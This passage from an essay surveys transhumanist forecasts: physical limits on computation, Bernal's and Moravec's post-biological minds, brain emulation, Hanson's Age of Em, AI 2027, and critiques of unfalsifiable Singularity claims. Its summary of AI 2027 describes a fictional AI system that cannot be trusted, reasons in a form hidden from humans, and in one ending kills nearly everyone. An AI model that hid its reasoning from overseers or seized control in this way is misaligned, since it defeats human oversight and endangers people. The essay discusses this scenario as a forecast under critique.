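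1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or joules per second. A civilization that captured all of this and used it only to erase bits at 300 K could erase at most

3.8 × 10^26 / 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second.

Drexler's processor would use about 6 × 10^−17 joules per instruction, roughly 20,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The real gap is smaller because an instruction usually erases many bits.

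Kurzweil's predicted civilization of 2099 performs 10^60 calculations per second. If each calculation erased one bit at 300 K, the civilization would need the output of more than seven trillion Suns, far more than there are stars in the Milky Way. It also could not reach that many stars in time, because a ship that left in 2026 at almost the speed of light would have only several thousand within reach by 2099.

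Kurzweil's figure is still not impossible, because the bound has exceptions. One is computing at a lower temperature. Erasing a bit at 30 K takes a tenth of the energy it takes at 300 K, so the same energy would erase ten times as many bits. But cold objects radiate heat very slowly. At 300 K, a sphere would need a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun to radiate away the Sun's whole output. At 30 K, it would need 10,000 times the area, and light would take about two days to cross it.

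Reversible computing makes a much bigger difference. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps a record of its steps, copies out the answer and then runs backward to clear the record. Such a machine needs more memory and time and must still erase its errors, but the energy calculation sets no fixed limit on how many steps it can perform. Kurzweil discusses reversible computing in his book, and his figure for 2099 depends on it or something equally effective.

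Even without these exceptions, we could infer very little from the bound about who was doing the computing. If a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's lower estimate, and each calculation erases one bit, the Sun could support about 10^31 minds of human size. It could also support a single enormous mind, or none if the civilization used the energy for something other than computing.

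Forecasting behavior from the bound requires an assumption about aims. In 2017 Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković assumed that an advanced civilization wants to do as much computing as possible. Because erasing bits takes less energy in the cold, it should save its energy and wait for the universe to cool, which they estimated could multiply the total computation by 10^30. This might explain why we see no aliens, since they could all be sleeping until then. In 2019 Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel objected that the estimate holds only if computers can get rid of their waste heat nowhere except into the background radiation of space. The universe still contains plenty of other places to put it, and waiting doesn't make those better. If they are right, even a civilization that wanted only to compute would have no reason to sleep.

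## How have forecasters described post-biological minds in detail?

Physical limits leave open who would be doing the computing, and why. Several writers have tried to answer these questions, one in enough detail to give the height of the workers and the size of their cities. J. D. Bernal drew mainly on physiology, Hans Moravec on evolution and the price of computers, and Robin Hanson on economics. These choices largely determined which parts of the posthuman world each could describe.

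### Bernal's brain in a cylinder

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal, a young scientist at Cambridge, began by dividing human effort into struggles with inanimate nature, with living things (including the human body) and with human desires. For each struggle, he assumed that progress would continue while everything else stayed the same. He then combined the results and checked that they were consistent.

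Bernal left out discoveries that nobody had yet imagined. He admitted a considerable chance that one of them would "turn aside the whole course of development", but he accepted that risk because he thought anyone deterred by it would have to give up prediction altogether. Popper's objection, published 28 years later, is more or less the same point. Bernal also thought nobody could predict how fast each field would advance, so he gave no timetable.

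Bernal based his account of the body on facts of his own day. He reckoned that a civilized worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food, which makes the body an inefficient way to keep a mind going. Experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive by supplying it with blood, and because nerve impulses are electrical, he thought surgeons should be able to connect nerves to instruments. After 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, a person would undergo a long and unpleasant operation and emerge as a brain in a short, rigid cylinder. The brain would float in fluid, supplied by an artificial heart and lungs, and would have eyes that looked into periscopes and microscopes and limbs built like a crab's. It might last 300 to 1,000 years.

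If surgeons can connect a nerve to a machine, they can also connect it to another brain, by wire or by radio. Bernal expected permanently linked brains to become a *compound mind*, whose members would add their memories to a shared store before they died, so that the mind could outlive all its original members.

Nearly all of this concerns the structure of minds and bodies. Bernal was much less confident about what such beings would want. He couldn't guess what shapes they would choose for the sake of beauty, and he thought psychology was hardly further along than physics had been in Aristotle's time. He asked readers to treat his description of the body as a fable, but a newspaper notice headed *The Man of the Future* still called the book "briskly dogmatic". Yet in the last chapter he gave his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of coming true, though that wording leaves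 open how closely the outcome would have to match.

The discovery Bernal hadn't imagined was the electronic computer. In his future, brain cells do nearly all the thinking for a very long time, and when engineers replace functions such as memory, they mostly use artificial living material. Computers arrived less than twenty years after his forecast, and most forecasters since have imagined minds made of computers.

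### Moravec's mind children

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to do a brain's work. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), starts from the retina. It sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting about ten results per second. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce a comparable result, so the retina does the work of

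10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

Scaling this up to the whole brain is harder, because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise and got 10^13 instructions per second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

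The compromise hardly affects the predicted date, even though it looks arbitrary. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a discussion of a later version of the argument, Sandberg counted connections in the cortex instead and got 10^16, a hundred times the figure Moravec was using by then. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec assumed in that version, a hundredfold underestimate delays the result by less than seven years.

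Whether hardware limits AI progress matters much more. Hanson pointed out that if it does, firing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest would speed up progress. Moravec modeled this. He assumed that there are 1,000 researchers, that each one's computer costs as much as their salary, and that human-level AI needs a million times the power of those computers. If power doubles every year, they succeed in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computers of the others saves a year. Keeping only ten, with machines a hundred times as expensive, could bring the date forward to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, because the curve predicts only when the hardware will be ready.

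Moravec kept adjusting his dates. In 1978 he thought a crash program might produce a humanlike machine in ten years. According to the preface to his book *Robot*, published online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he expected humanlike performance in a $10,000 computer forty years after 1988, and then in a $1,000 computer forty years after 1998. *Robot* also predicts four generations of robots, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, each taking ten years to develop. Evolution took about 300 million years for the first of these steps and 50 million for the last. Moravec guessed that this even pace was too fast in the short run and too slow in the long run.

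### From faster thought to shared memories

*After Life* also describes what might happen to a human mind in a machine. A robot surgeon copies the brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient stays awake. Before the surgeon removes each layer, the patient can press a button to try out its replacement. Afterwards the patient turns up a speed control and thinks a thousand times faster.

Moravec then works out the consequences. At that speed a month lasts about 83 subjective years, so the first problem is boredom. The patient edits the program to postpone boredom. This allows longer trains of thought, which require more memory. No mind can hold all the knowledge of a fast-moving civilization, so people exchange skills and memories as they need them. Eventually, most of what anyone remembers happened to somebody else. Fragments of minds combine and separate so freely that words like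 "life" and "death" lose their present meaning.

The reasoning is impressive, but each step depends on the one before. If memories are too entangled with the rest of a brain to move separately, the exchange never starts and the later steps fail too.

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, describes the society these beings would form. Humans live comfortably on Earth on taxes from robot companies. Anyone who wants to exceed certain limits must give up legal standing as a human being and leave the planet. In space, these former humans and former companies, which he calls *Exes*, redesign themselves, trade, merge and sometimes eat one another. He still expects most of them to behave decently, because Exes live a very long time and can remember billions of acquaintances, which would make a bad reputation ruinous.

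The argument about reputation seems to conflict with the argument about memory. A reputation is valuable only if others can recognize its owner later. An Ex that cheated its neighbors could swap most of its memories and merge with a stranger, leaving it unclear whom to blame. Moravec might reply that Exes would keep records of such mergers, or refuse to deal with anyone with a gap in their history. But then Exes would have a strong reason not to merge as freely as *After Life* suggests.

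Moravec acknowledged the limits of his forecasts. Of the diversity of life among the Exes he wrote "My imagination balks", and in his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* he called extrapolation, analogy, abstraction and reason "totally inadequate" for seeing that far ahead. His estimates of quantities have a firmer basis, though they can't be used to predict traits such as honesty. *Pigs in Cyberspace* allows 10^18 bits for a simulated person with a body and surroundings, and counts about 10^56 atoms in the solar system. If ten atoms could store one bit, there would be room for about 10^37 such people.

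### A roadmap for copying brains

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how someone might make a post-biological mind, but includes almost nothing about what that mind would then do. The report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford that deliberately left out social consequences and questions of personal identity.

The procedure has three stages. Technicians preserve a brain, slice it and scan the slices with a microscope. Software then traces the neurons, finds the connections between them and estimates how each part behaves. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and usually a simulated environment.

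The result has to be an *emulation*, which reproduces the internal causes of behavior, and not just a *simulation*, which only has to produce the same behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

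An emulation doesn't have to copy everything. The roadmap's central assumption is *scale separation*, which means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler model can capture. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate one by tracking its bits and ignoring its electrons. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation may be infeasible if brains lack scale separation, as turbulent fluids do.

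They list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. Most of the workshop participants thought emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The choice has a large effect on the hardware needed:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year a $1 million computer could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10^18 | 2019 |
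| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10^22 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10^25 | 2044 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

The dates assume that computers keep improving at their past rate, and they cover only the hardware. Even so, disagreement among experts over two levels shifts the forecast by 25 years. For scanning, the participants wanted a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. A 1.2-liter brain contains about 10^21 blocks of that size, so at one byte each the raw scan would fill a billion one-terabyte disks.

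The roadmap is unusually clear about what would count as success. The lower levels are a complete list of the brain's parts and a complete scan. At higher levels, a *species generic* emulation behaves like a human, though not any particular one, and an *individual* emulation resembles the original brain more than any other brain. The milestones run from a worm through insects and mice to humans. At the insect stage, researchers could train an insect before scanning it and check whether the emulation retained the training. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. They also adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs a technology in theory should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them.

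Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues report large improvements. Researchers have mapped every connection in several fruit fly brains, and the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the price may approach $1 per neuron by 2030. But nobody has yet recorded every spike of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal, not even the worm, which has only 302. Experts still disagree about which details matter, the main open question in 2008. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is a few decades away.

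### The economics of copied workers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) begins where the roadmap stops, assuming that emulation works, is cheap, and arrives before any other sort of AI can do most human jobs. It also assumes that nobody understands emulated minds well enough to redesign them much. This fits the roadmap, which supposes that engineers can copy the parts of a brain without knowing how those parts produce thought. An emulation, or *em*, is therefore an ordinary person in most respects, but others can copy, pause, store, speed up or slow down its mind.

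Most of Hanson's claims follow from applying standard economics to that exception. For example, raising and training a human lawyer takes over twenty years, so lawyers' wages rise when demand for them does. An employer of ems can copy the best lawyer in an afternoon. If an hour of legal work sells for $10, and the computer, energy and cooling for an hour of em time cost $1, someone will keep making copies until the extra lawyers push the price down to about $1. Many ems might refuse to work for so little, but a few willing ones are enough, because employers can copy those. Malthus made the same argument about wages and births in 1798, but copying ems is much faster than raising children.

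Competition also makes the population less varied. Employers who can have any number of copies of the best person for a job have little use for the second best, and Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand humans. Some copies exist only to do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Humans can't compete for jobs at these wages, so they live on investments, if they have any.

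Hanson guesses that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and several of his other claims depend on this number. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, so such an em would take a ten-thousandth. Light can travel 15 kilometers and back in that time, so two ems further apart than that would notice a delay in conversation. Ems would therefore crowd into a few very dense cities, which would be hot because of all the computers. Most ems would live and work in virtual reality. Those who need a physical body would get a small one, because short limbs can move back and forth faster than long ones. A mind a thousand times as fast as ours would suit a body a thousandth as tall as ours, or a little under two millimeters.

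Some of these claims are more secure than others. The argument about wages assumes only cheap copying and some competition. If governments limited the number of copies, wages could stay high, though Hanson thinks places that did so would fall behind. The claim about cities would still hold at a hundred times human speed, with a radius of 150 kilometers instead of 15, but the cities would be much less crowded. Hanson's prediction that ems will be more religious than people in rich countries are today rests on correlations among present-day humans, and could easily be wrong even if everything else in the book came true.

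### How fast could an economy grow?

Hanson had earlier been skeptical about sudden growth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for an economy to grow as fast as computers improve. In his model, investors will put a fraction s of capital into making more capital only if the total return on investment reaches

A = (p − an)/(i − as).

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, a is their aversion to risk, and i is the share of a project's benefits that the investor keeps. He used p = 3 percent, n = 1.4 percent, a = 1 and i = 0.5. When s is 0.34, his estimate for 1995, A is 10 percent. When s is 0.49, A is 160 percent, and the economy grows by sA, or about 78 percent a year.

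So very fast growth is possible in principle, but A is the return on the worst project that anyone still thinks worth funding. To raise it that far, a technology has to improve nearly every kind of investment at once. Cheap computers don't, because a shortage of people who know how to use them soon limits the gains. In 1998 Hanson doubted that any single technology could do this quickly, and expected the gradual effect of all new technologies to take about a century and a half. A worker whom employers can copy is a much better candidate than a faster computer, because copying removes the shortage of skilled people.

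For a figure, Hanson turned to history. In a paper of 2000 and several later essays he described the past of the human economy as a series of *growth modes*, in each of which it doubled at a fairly steady rate:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | About 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| The next mode, if the pattern continues | 20 days to three months | 60 to 280 times |

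*The Age of Em* describes an economy that doubles every month or so. If it doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. This would feel slow to the ems. A mind running a thousand times as fast as ours would experience a month as about 83 years, so ems would see much less growth in each subjective year than we do in a year. Hanson ends his account after a year or two, when he expects something else to take over, and he doesn't claim to know what.

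Two speedups are very little evidence for a third, and the estimates for foragers are rough because no counts were made at the time. Fisher and Severini mention a discouraging precedent in the historian Henry Adams, who extended the growth in coal output to human thought in general and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Hanson's forecast is more careful, but the table alone gives no reason why the next mode should involve ems, or why there should be a next mode at all. That reason has to come from the economic argument, which works only if mines, factories and power stations can double every month.

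### Is Hanson's future too detailed, or too human?

Reviewers mostly accepted Hanson's economics but questioned his portrayal of the ems themselves. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubted in 2016 that they would stay so human. If competition is as fierce as Hanson says, employers will pay for anything that makes a mind more productive, and will eventually edit out friendship or daydreaming if these reduce productivity. Hanson relies on the difficulty of editing minds to prevent this. Editing may remain difficult for a while, but an economy with billions of very fast neuroscientists would presumably work on the problem.

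The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objected that owners would copy only the most docile people and treat them as slaves. If Caplan is right, Hanson's predictions about cities and growth would change very little, because an em would cost the same to run, but almost everything about the ems' lives would be different.

The most damaging objection today is that emulation comes first in Hanson's scenario, but developers have made far more progress by training AI from scratch than by copying brains. If that continues, most of the book describes a world that will never exist, even if all its reasoning is correct.

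Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of the futures that met his assumptions, and in at least 10 percent of all futures. He defends the detail by arguing that economists and other social scientists already know a good deal about how people respond to wages, crowding and competition, but few have applied it to the future. He complains that people who call the future unknowable have seldom tried this sort of analysis and failed. Historians also write long books about societies that left few records, but their claims about ancient Rome, for example, can be checked against newly found inscriptions, while Hanson's forecasts can't be checked until ems exist.

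### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and three co-authors in April 2025. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems from scratch and uses them to do its research. The systems become better programmers than any human in March 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The story has two endings. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after finding evidence that it can't be trusted, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Otherwise, at least a small group of humans remains in charge.

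The authors derived all this from trends in computing power and AI performance, about 25 role-playing exercises, and comments from more than a hundred readers. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, but the story is most detailed where they think the most will happen. It covers 2025 and 2026 in periods of several months, 2027 month by month, and the years after that much more quickly, with a brief look at 2035. The number of Agent-4 copies and their goals are described in more detail than their thoughts, because the copies reason in a form that humans can't read.

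The authors' own dates were never quite the scenario's. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028 when it came out, and some of his co-authors expected a longer wait. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecasting models behind it. One of them allowed for each doubling in the length of the tasks that AI can finish to take 10 percent less time than the doubling before. If the first takes T months, then infinitely many doublings take

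T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

months. With T at four and a half months, AI can finish tasks of any length within four years, almost regardless of how capable it was at the start. The authors corrected some errors, and in December 2025 they replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three years later. In April 2026 they moved their personal estimates earlier again, by roughly a year and a half.

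In February 2026 the forecasters checked their own predictions and found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected AI to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on a test of repairing real software, and the best systems scored about 75 percent. In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028.

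AI has since advanced faster than the scenario predicted in at least one field, mathematics. In the scenario, the leading AI of early 2026 resembles a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. Nothing in the scenario resembles what happened in September 2026, when AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The claims that made the scenario famous are all about 2027 or later, so nobody could grade them by the end of 2026.

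### The price of detail

Every detail that a forecaster adds is another chance to be wrong. Suppose that a scenario needs ten conditions to hold, that each has an 80 percent chance, and that they are independent. The chance that all ten hold is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percent. For an even chance of being right about everything, each condition would need a probability of about 93 percent.

People are bad at noticing that adding detail to a prediction makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, though two events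 together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Adding the invasion made the story easier to believe because it supplied a reason for the break.

The figure of 11 percent is correct only if the conditions are independent, and real conditions rarely are. If all ten depend on a single cause, such as whether brains have scale separation, the chance that all of them hold may be nearly 80 percent. Conditions can also conflict, as Moravec's reputations and shared memories seem to, and then the chance could be close to zero.

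It is also rather a harsh test. With ten independent conditions at 80 percent, the forecaster should expect to be right about eight of them, and the chance that no more than two fail is about 68 percent. A forecast can be useful with several conditions wrong if they are mostly separate, as Hanson's claims about religion and city size are. But if each condition depends on the one before it, as in Moravec's account of the speeded-up mind, one early failure ruins the rest.

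*AI 2027* replies that its story was never expected to match events exactly. A forecaster who has to say what happens each month can't just say that things will move fast, and must decide how many copies of an AI are running, who knows about them and what the government does. Critics can then challenge a particular step, as titotal did. This makes scenarios worth writing but gives readers little reason to believe them, and a vivid story can easily persuade people who never look at its assumptions.

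In 1998 Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, suggested using a matrix of scenarios in place of a single story. The forecaster chooses a few uncertain questions and considers every combination of answers. For example, the questions might be whether emulation or some other AI comes first, and whether one group or many groups control it. That gives four futures. Hanson's is the one with emulation first and many competitors, and readers can easily see the three he left out.

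A matrix of possible futures grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, too many to describe each at book length. A forecaster has to keep the questions few and the descriptions short, which means giving up most of the detail that made *The Age of Em* worth arguing about. A complete matrix also covers every possible outcome, so it can't turn out to be wrong unless the forecaster says which futures are more likely than others.

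## Why have transhumanist forecasts been called unfalsifiable?

Critics mean several things when they call a transhumanist forecast unfalsifiable. Popper used the word for claims that no possible observation would contradict. Critics also apply it to forecasts that have no deadline, use vague language, or involve machines that can apparently do anything. Some apply it to people who refuse to discuss life after the Singularity, or who talk about a possible future as if it were certain. A forecaster can answer some of these complaints by adding a date or defining a word, but others are harder to answer.

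### No deadline

The claim "Posthumans will exist one day" can never be shown to be false, because if there are none in the year 10,000, they could still appear later. Popper pointed out that this is true of every claim of this form. His example was the claim that some series of Latin couplets will make the Devil appear if a person recites it in the right way at the right time and place. One appearance would prove the claim, but no number of failures could disprove it, because there would still be other couplets to try.

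In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) accused futurists of believing that whatever is possible and desirable will become practical "in the fullness of time". He wrote that the champions of artificial intelligence had always been wrong about its imminent arrival, but that this never seemed to matter to them because they treated Moore's law as a guarantee.

Carrico thought Moore's law was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI soon than a growing pile of sand was. AI turned out to be an unlucky example, since thirteen years later it was solving famous problems in mathematics. But his complaint doesn't depend on the example. People risk nothing by making a claim with no deadline, because it can't turn out to be wrong, even though it may turn out to be right.

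The obvious remedy is a date, or a range of dates with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance that posthumans will appear within the next hundred years, thinks every year of the century equally likely, and otherwise expects them never to appear. After fifty years without posthumans, the chance that they will still appear is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Singularity a 50 percent chance of ever happening, spread evenly over the next hundred years. If ninety years pass without it, that chance falls to about 9 percent. The forecaster loses confidence with every year that passes, even though no single year refutes the forecast. If the same 50 percent were spread over a million years, fifty years of waiting would make almost no difference.

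Forecasters can also move their dates, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did after publishing *AI 2027*. People should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, even if this may look slippery. Moving a date avoids refutation only if the forecasters never count the old date as a miss, and Kokotajlo's group published a comparison of its predictions with what had happened.

### Loose wording

A forecast can have a date and still be hard to refute. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2010 that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his predictions had "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable".

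Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewelry. The blogger Michael Anissimov, himself a transhumanist, counted this as a failure. Kurzweil replied that people carried computers in their shirt pockets and wore small music players on their sleeves. He stretched "embedded" to include devices merely carried in or attached to clothing.

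Kurzweil's general defense was to publish a long list of his predictions for 2009 and grade each one, so that anyone could dispute the grades. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody could check his predictions, but he chose the standard after seeing the result. "Commonly" might mean 5 percent of people or 60 percent, and "embedded" might mean sewn in or just carried. He and Anissimov would have had nothing to argue about if he had written in 1999 that one in ten new shirts would contain a processor sewn into the fabric.

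Rennie's complaint is therefore about how Kurzweil worded his forecasts, and a more careful writer could make the same forecasts without the loopholes. But precise wording makes a forecaster's record look worse, because some doubtful successes become clear failures.

### Machines that can do anything

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different complaint in 2017, in an essay on common mistakes in predicting AI. He imagined bringing Isaac Newton to the present and showing him an iPhone. Newton would have no idea how it worked, so he wouldn't know its limits. As an alchemist, he might well ask whether it could turn lead into gold, and he probably wouldn't guess that it needed charging. Brooks argued that we are in the same position with imaginary technology that is far enough from our own. Once it is indistinguishable from magic, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable".

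In 2008 the philosopher Don Ihde made a similar charge, writing that "technofantasy hype is the current code for magic". Max More replied the next year, in Metanexus' *H+*, that a technology is a fantasy only if it ignores the laws of physics as we understand them. He considered describing any physically possible technology to be exploratory engineering, however remarkable it sounds.

A recent example shows where this defense works. In December 2026 Sam Altman predicted that coming AI models might make it possible to build space elevators, nanobots or "some other sci-fi sounding thing", as Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports. A space elevator is a cable that runs from the ground to beyond geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, so that vehicles can climb it. The cable has to support its own weight, and it must be thickest at the height of that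 orbit. The ratio between its cross-section there and its cross-section at the ground is at least

e^(ρΦ/σ).

ρ is the density of the material, σ is its strength, and Φ is the energy needed to lift one kilogram to that height, about 48 million joules after allowing for the Earth's spin. For ordinary high-strength steel, the ratio is about 10^83, so a cable one millimeter thick at the ground would have to be wider than the observable universe. For carbon nanotubes with a strength of 50 billion pascals, it is only about 3.5. Researchers have measured strengths like that in tiny samples, but nobody has made a long cable that strong.

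People can therefore check whether anyone has overcome the known obstacle to Altman's elevator. Nobody knows what the other "sci-fi sounding thing" is, so it has no known obstacle to check.

More's standard is also too lenient. Most imaginary machines break no law of physics because nobody has described them in enough detail for physics to apply. Suppose somebody predicts that a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything. This would break no physical law, but nobody has calculated the limits of persuasion, so Brooks's complaint is fair. The forecaster could answer it by naming something the superintelligence could not persuade people to believe.

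### The horizon as an excuse

Some people avoid the risk of being wrong by declining to say anything about life after the Singularity. Transhumanists complained about this in the 1990s. Sandberg sorted ideas of the Singularity into a transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable, an inflection point, at which progress begins to slow, and a prediction horizon. He considered the transcension the most dangerous idea because people found it so overwhelming. Many discussions of it ended with someone saying that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, which he compared to believers ending an argument with "It is the Will of God". Bostrom complained in 1998 that making unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity tended to create "a mental block".

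Vinge suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations may be so weird that there is no way to interact with them. His explanation shows why such forecasts have been called unfalsifiable, since it fits whether astronomers find nothing or find something baffling. Bostrom disagreed with Vinge because he expected a superintelligence to colonize space. Astronomers would contradict Bostrom's forecast if they found an old superintelligence that had never colonized space.

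The strong claim that nobody can predict anything is falsifiable, since one good forecast would refute it. But people who use it as an excuse usually make exceptions. For example, they may say that the world after the Singularity is beyond human understanding and also that it will be wonderful, although the first claim would leave them no grounds for the second.

Altman came fairly close to this in December. Sanders reports that Altman found it hard to have a strong intuition about what much smarter models could do, and that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. Altman also said that people looking back in 20 or 30 years would not believe how bad life is now. These statements can be consistent, because a long-run trend may be easier to predict than events in a particular year. But anyone who uses that defense can no longer claim that nothing can be known.

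In the same interview, Altman treated the prediction horizon as something governments could postpone. He wanted a limit on how intelligent AI could become relative to humans, so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future". Under this proposal, unpredictability is a problem to solve rather than a reason to stop asking questions.

### From "if" to "when"

Forecasters sometimes treat a possibility as a fact. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described this habit in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of how ethicists were writing about nanotechnology. For example, a writer suggests that a brain implant might let people share their thoughts, then asks what society should do about people who can read one another's minds. The implant now seems inevitable and the question urgent. Nordmann thought that ethical concern was a scarce resource, which ethicists should not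 waste on incredible futures.

Suppose an implant has a 5 percent chance of ever working, and would lead to serious inequality in 90 percent of the cases where it worked. The chance that it causes serious inequality is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. A reader who forgets that the 90 percent applies only if the implant works will think the chance is 90 percent.

A conditional forecast is also hard to prove wrong. No observation can contradict "If people upload their minds, they will stop fearing death" until people upload their minds. A writer can fill a whole book with such forecasts, and none can be tested until its condition is met.

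Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists who avoided speculative scenarios would leave society unprepared for some important problems. How much attention a scenario deserves also depends on what people value and how much is at stake. This seems right. Most houses never burn down, but their owners still buy insurance, and they have to buy it before a fire starts.

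Insurers, however, estimate how likely a risk is. Roache's argument is a good defense of discussing unlikely futures, but not of making them sound likely. Hanson avoided Nordmann's complaint by estimating how often his forecasts about emulated minds would be useful. Carrico adds a political reason for keeping forecasts conditional: people who regard a technology as inevitable stop asking who wants it, who will benefit and who will be worse off.

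### Has the Singularity already begun?

The word "Singularity" has become a good example of loose wording. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing inside can return. According to general relativity, a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing it, and no instrument they carried could detect the crossing. We should therefore expect life to feel fairly normal for now whether Altman was right or wrong, so we can't test his claim by how normal life feels.

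Altman's essay also included forecasts that people could check. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, quotes his expectation that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 clearly fulfilled the first forecast. The second is harder to prove wrong than it looks, because Altman wrote only that such robots "may" arrive, which is compatible with none arriving.

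In July 2026 Altman said that the world was "in the singularity", though he denied that there was a single tipping point. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that on this view people could treat each new AI ability as another sign that the transformation had arrived. In December, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, quoted Altman as saying that the San Francisco crowd was right that we are "on the eve of the singularity". Altman had therefore placed humanity past the event horizon, then in the Singularity, and then on the eve of it. People speak loosely on podcasts, and he may have meant something different each time, but a word that can be used in all these ways is not much use in a forecast.

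*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects many of the similar declarations that other people made in 2026. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". In May, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the singularity's "foothills". The same article reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

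According to Stripe's figures, the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled from January, and new sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year. Anyone with the data can check these figures, but they measure new businesses rather than AI progress. A recession could reverse the growth while AI continued to improve.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast that is closer to being testable. In a speech to the International Monetary Fund in October, reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said that the Singularity had begun and that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years. He pointed out that research productivity had been falling for half a century, even as the number of researchers grew. If it were still falling in 2032, his forecast would look wrong. But he gave no figure or deadline, so he could still say that the forecast needed more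 time.

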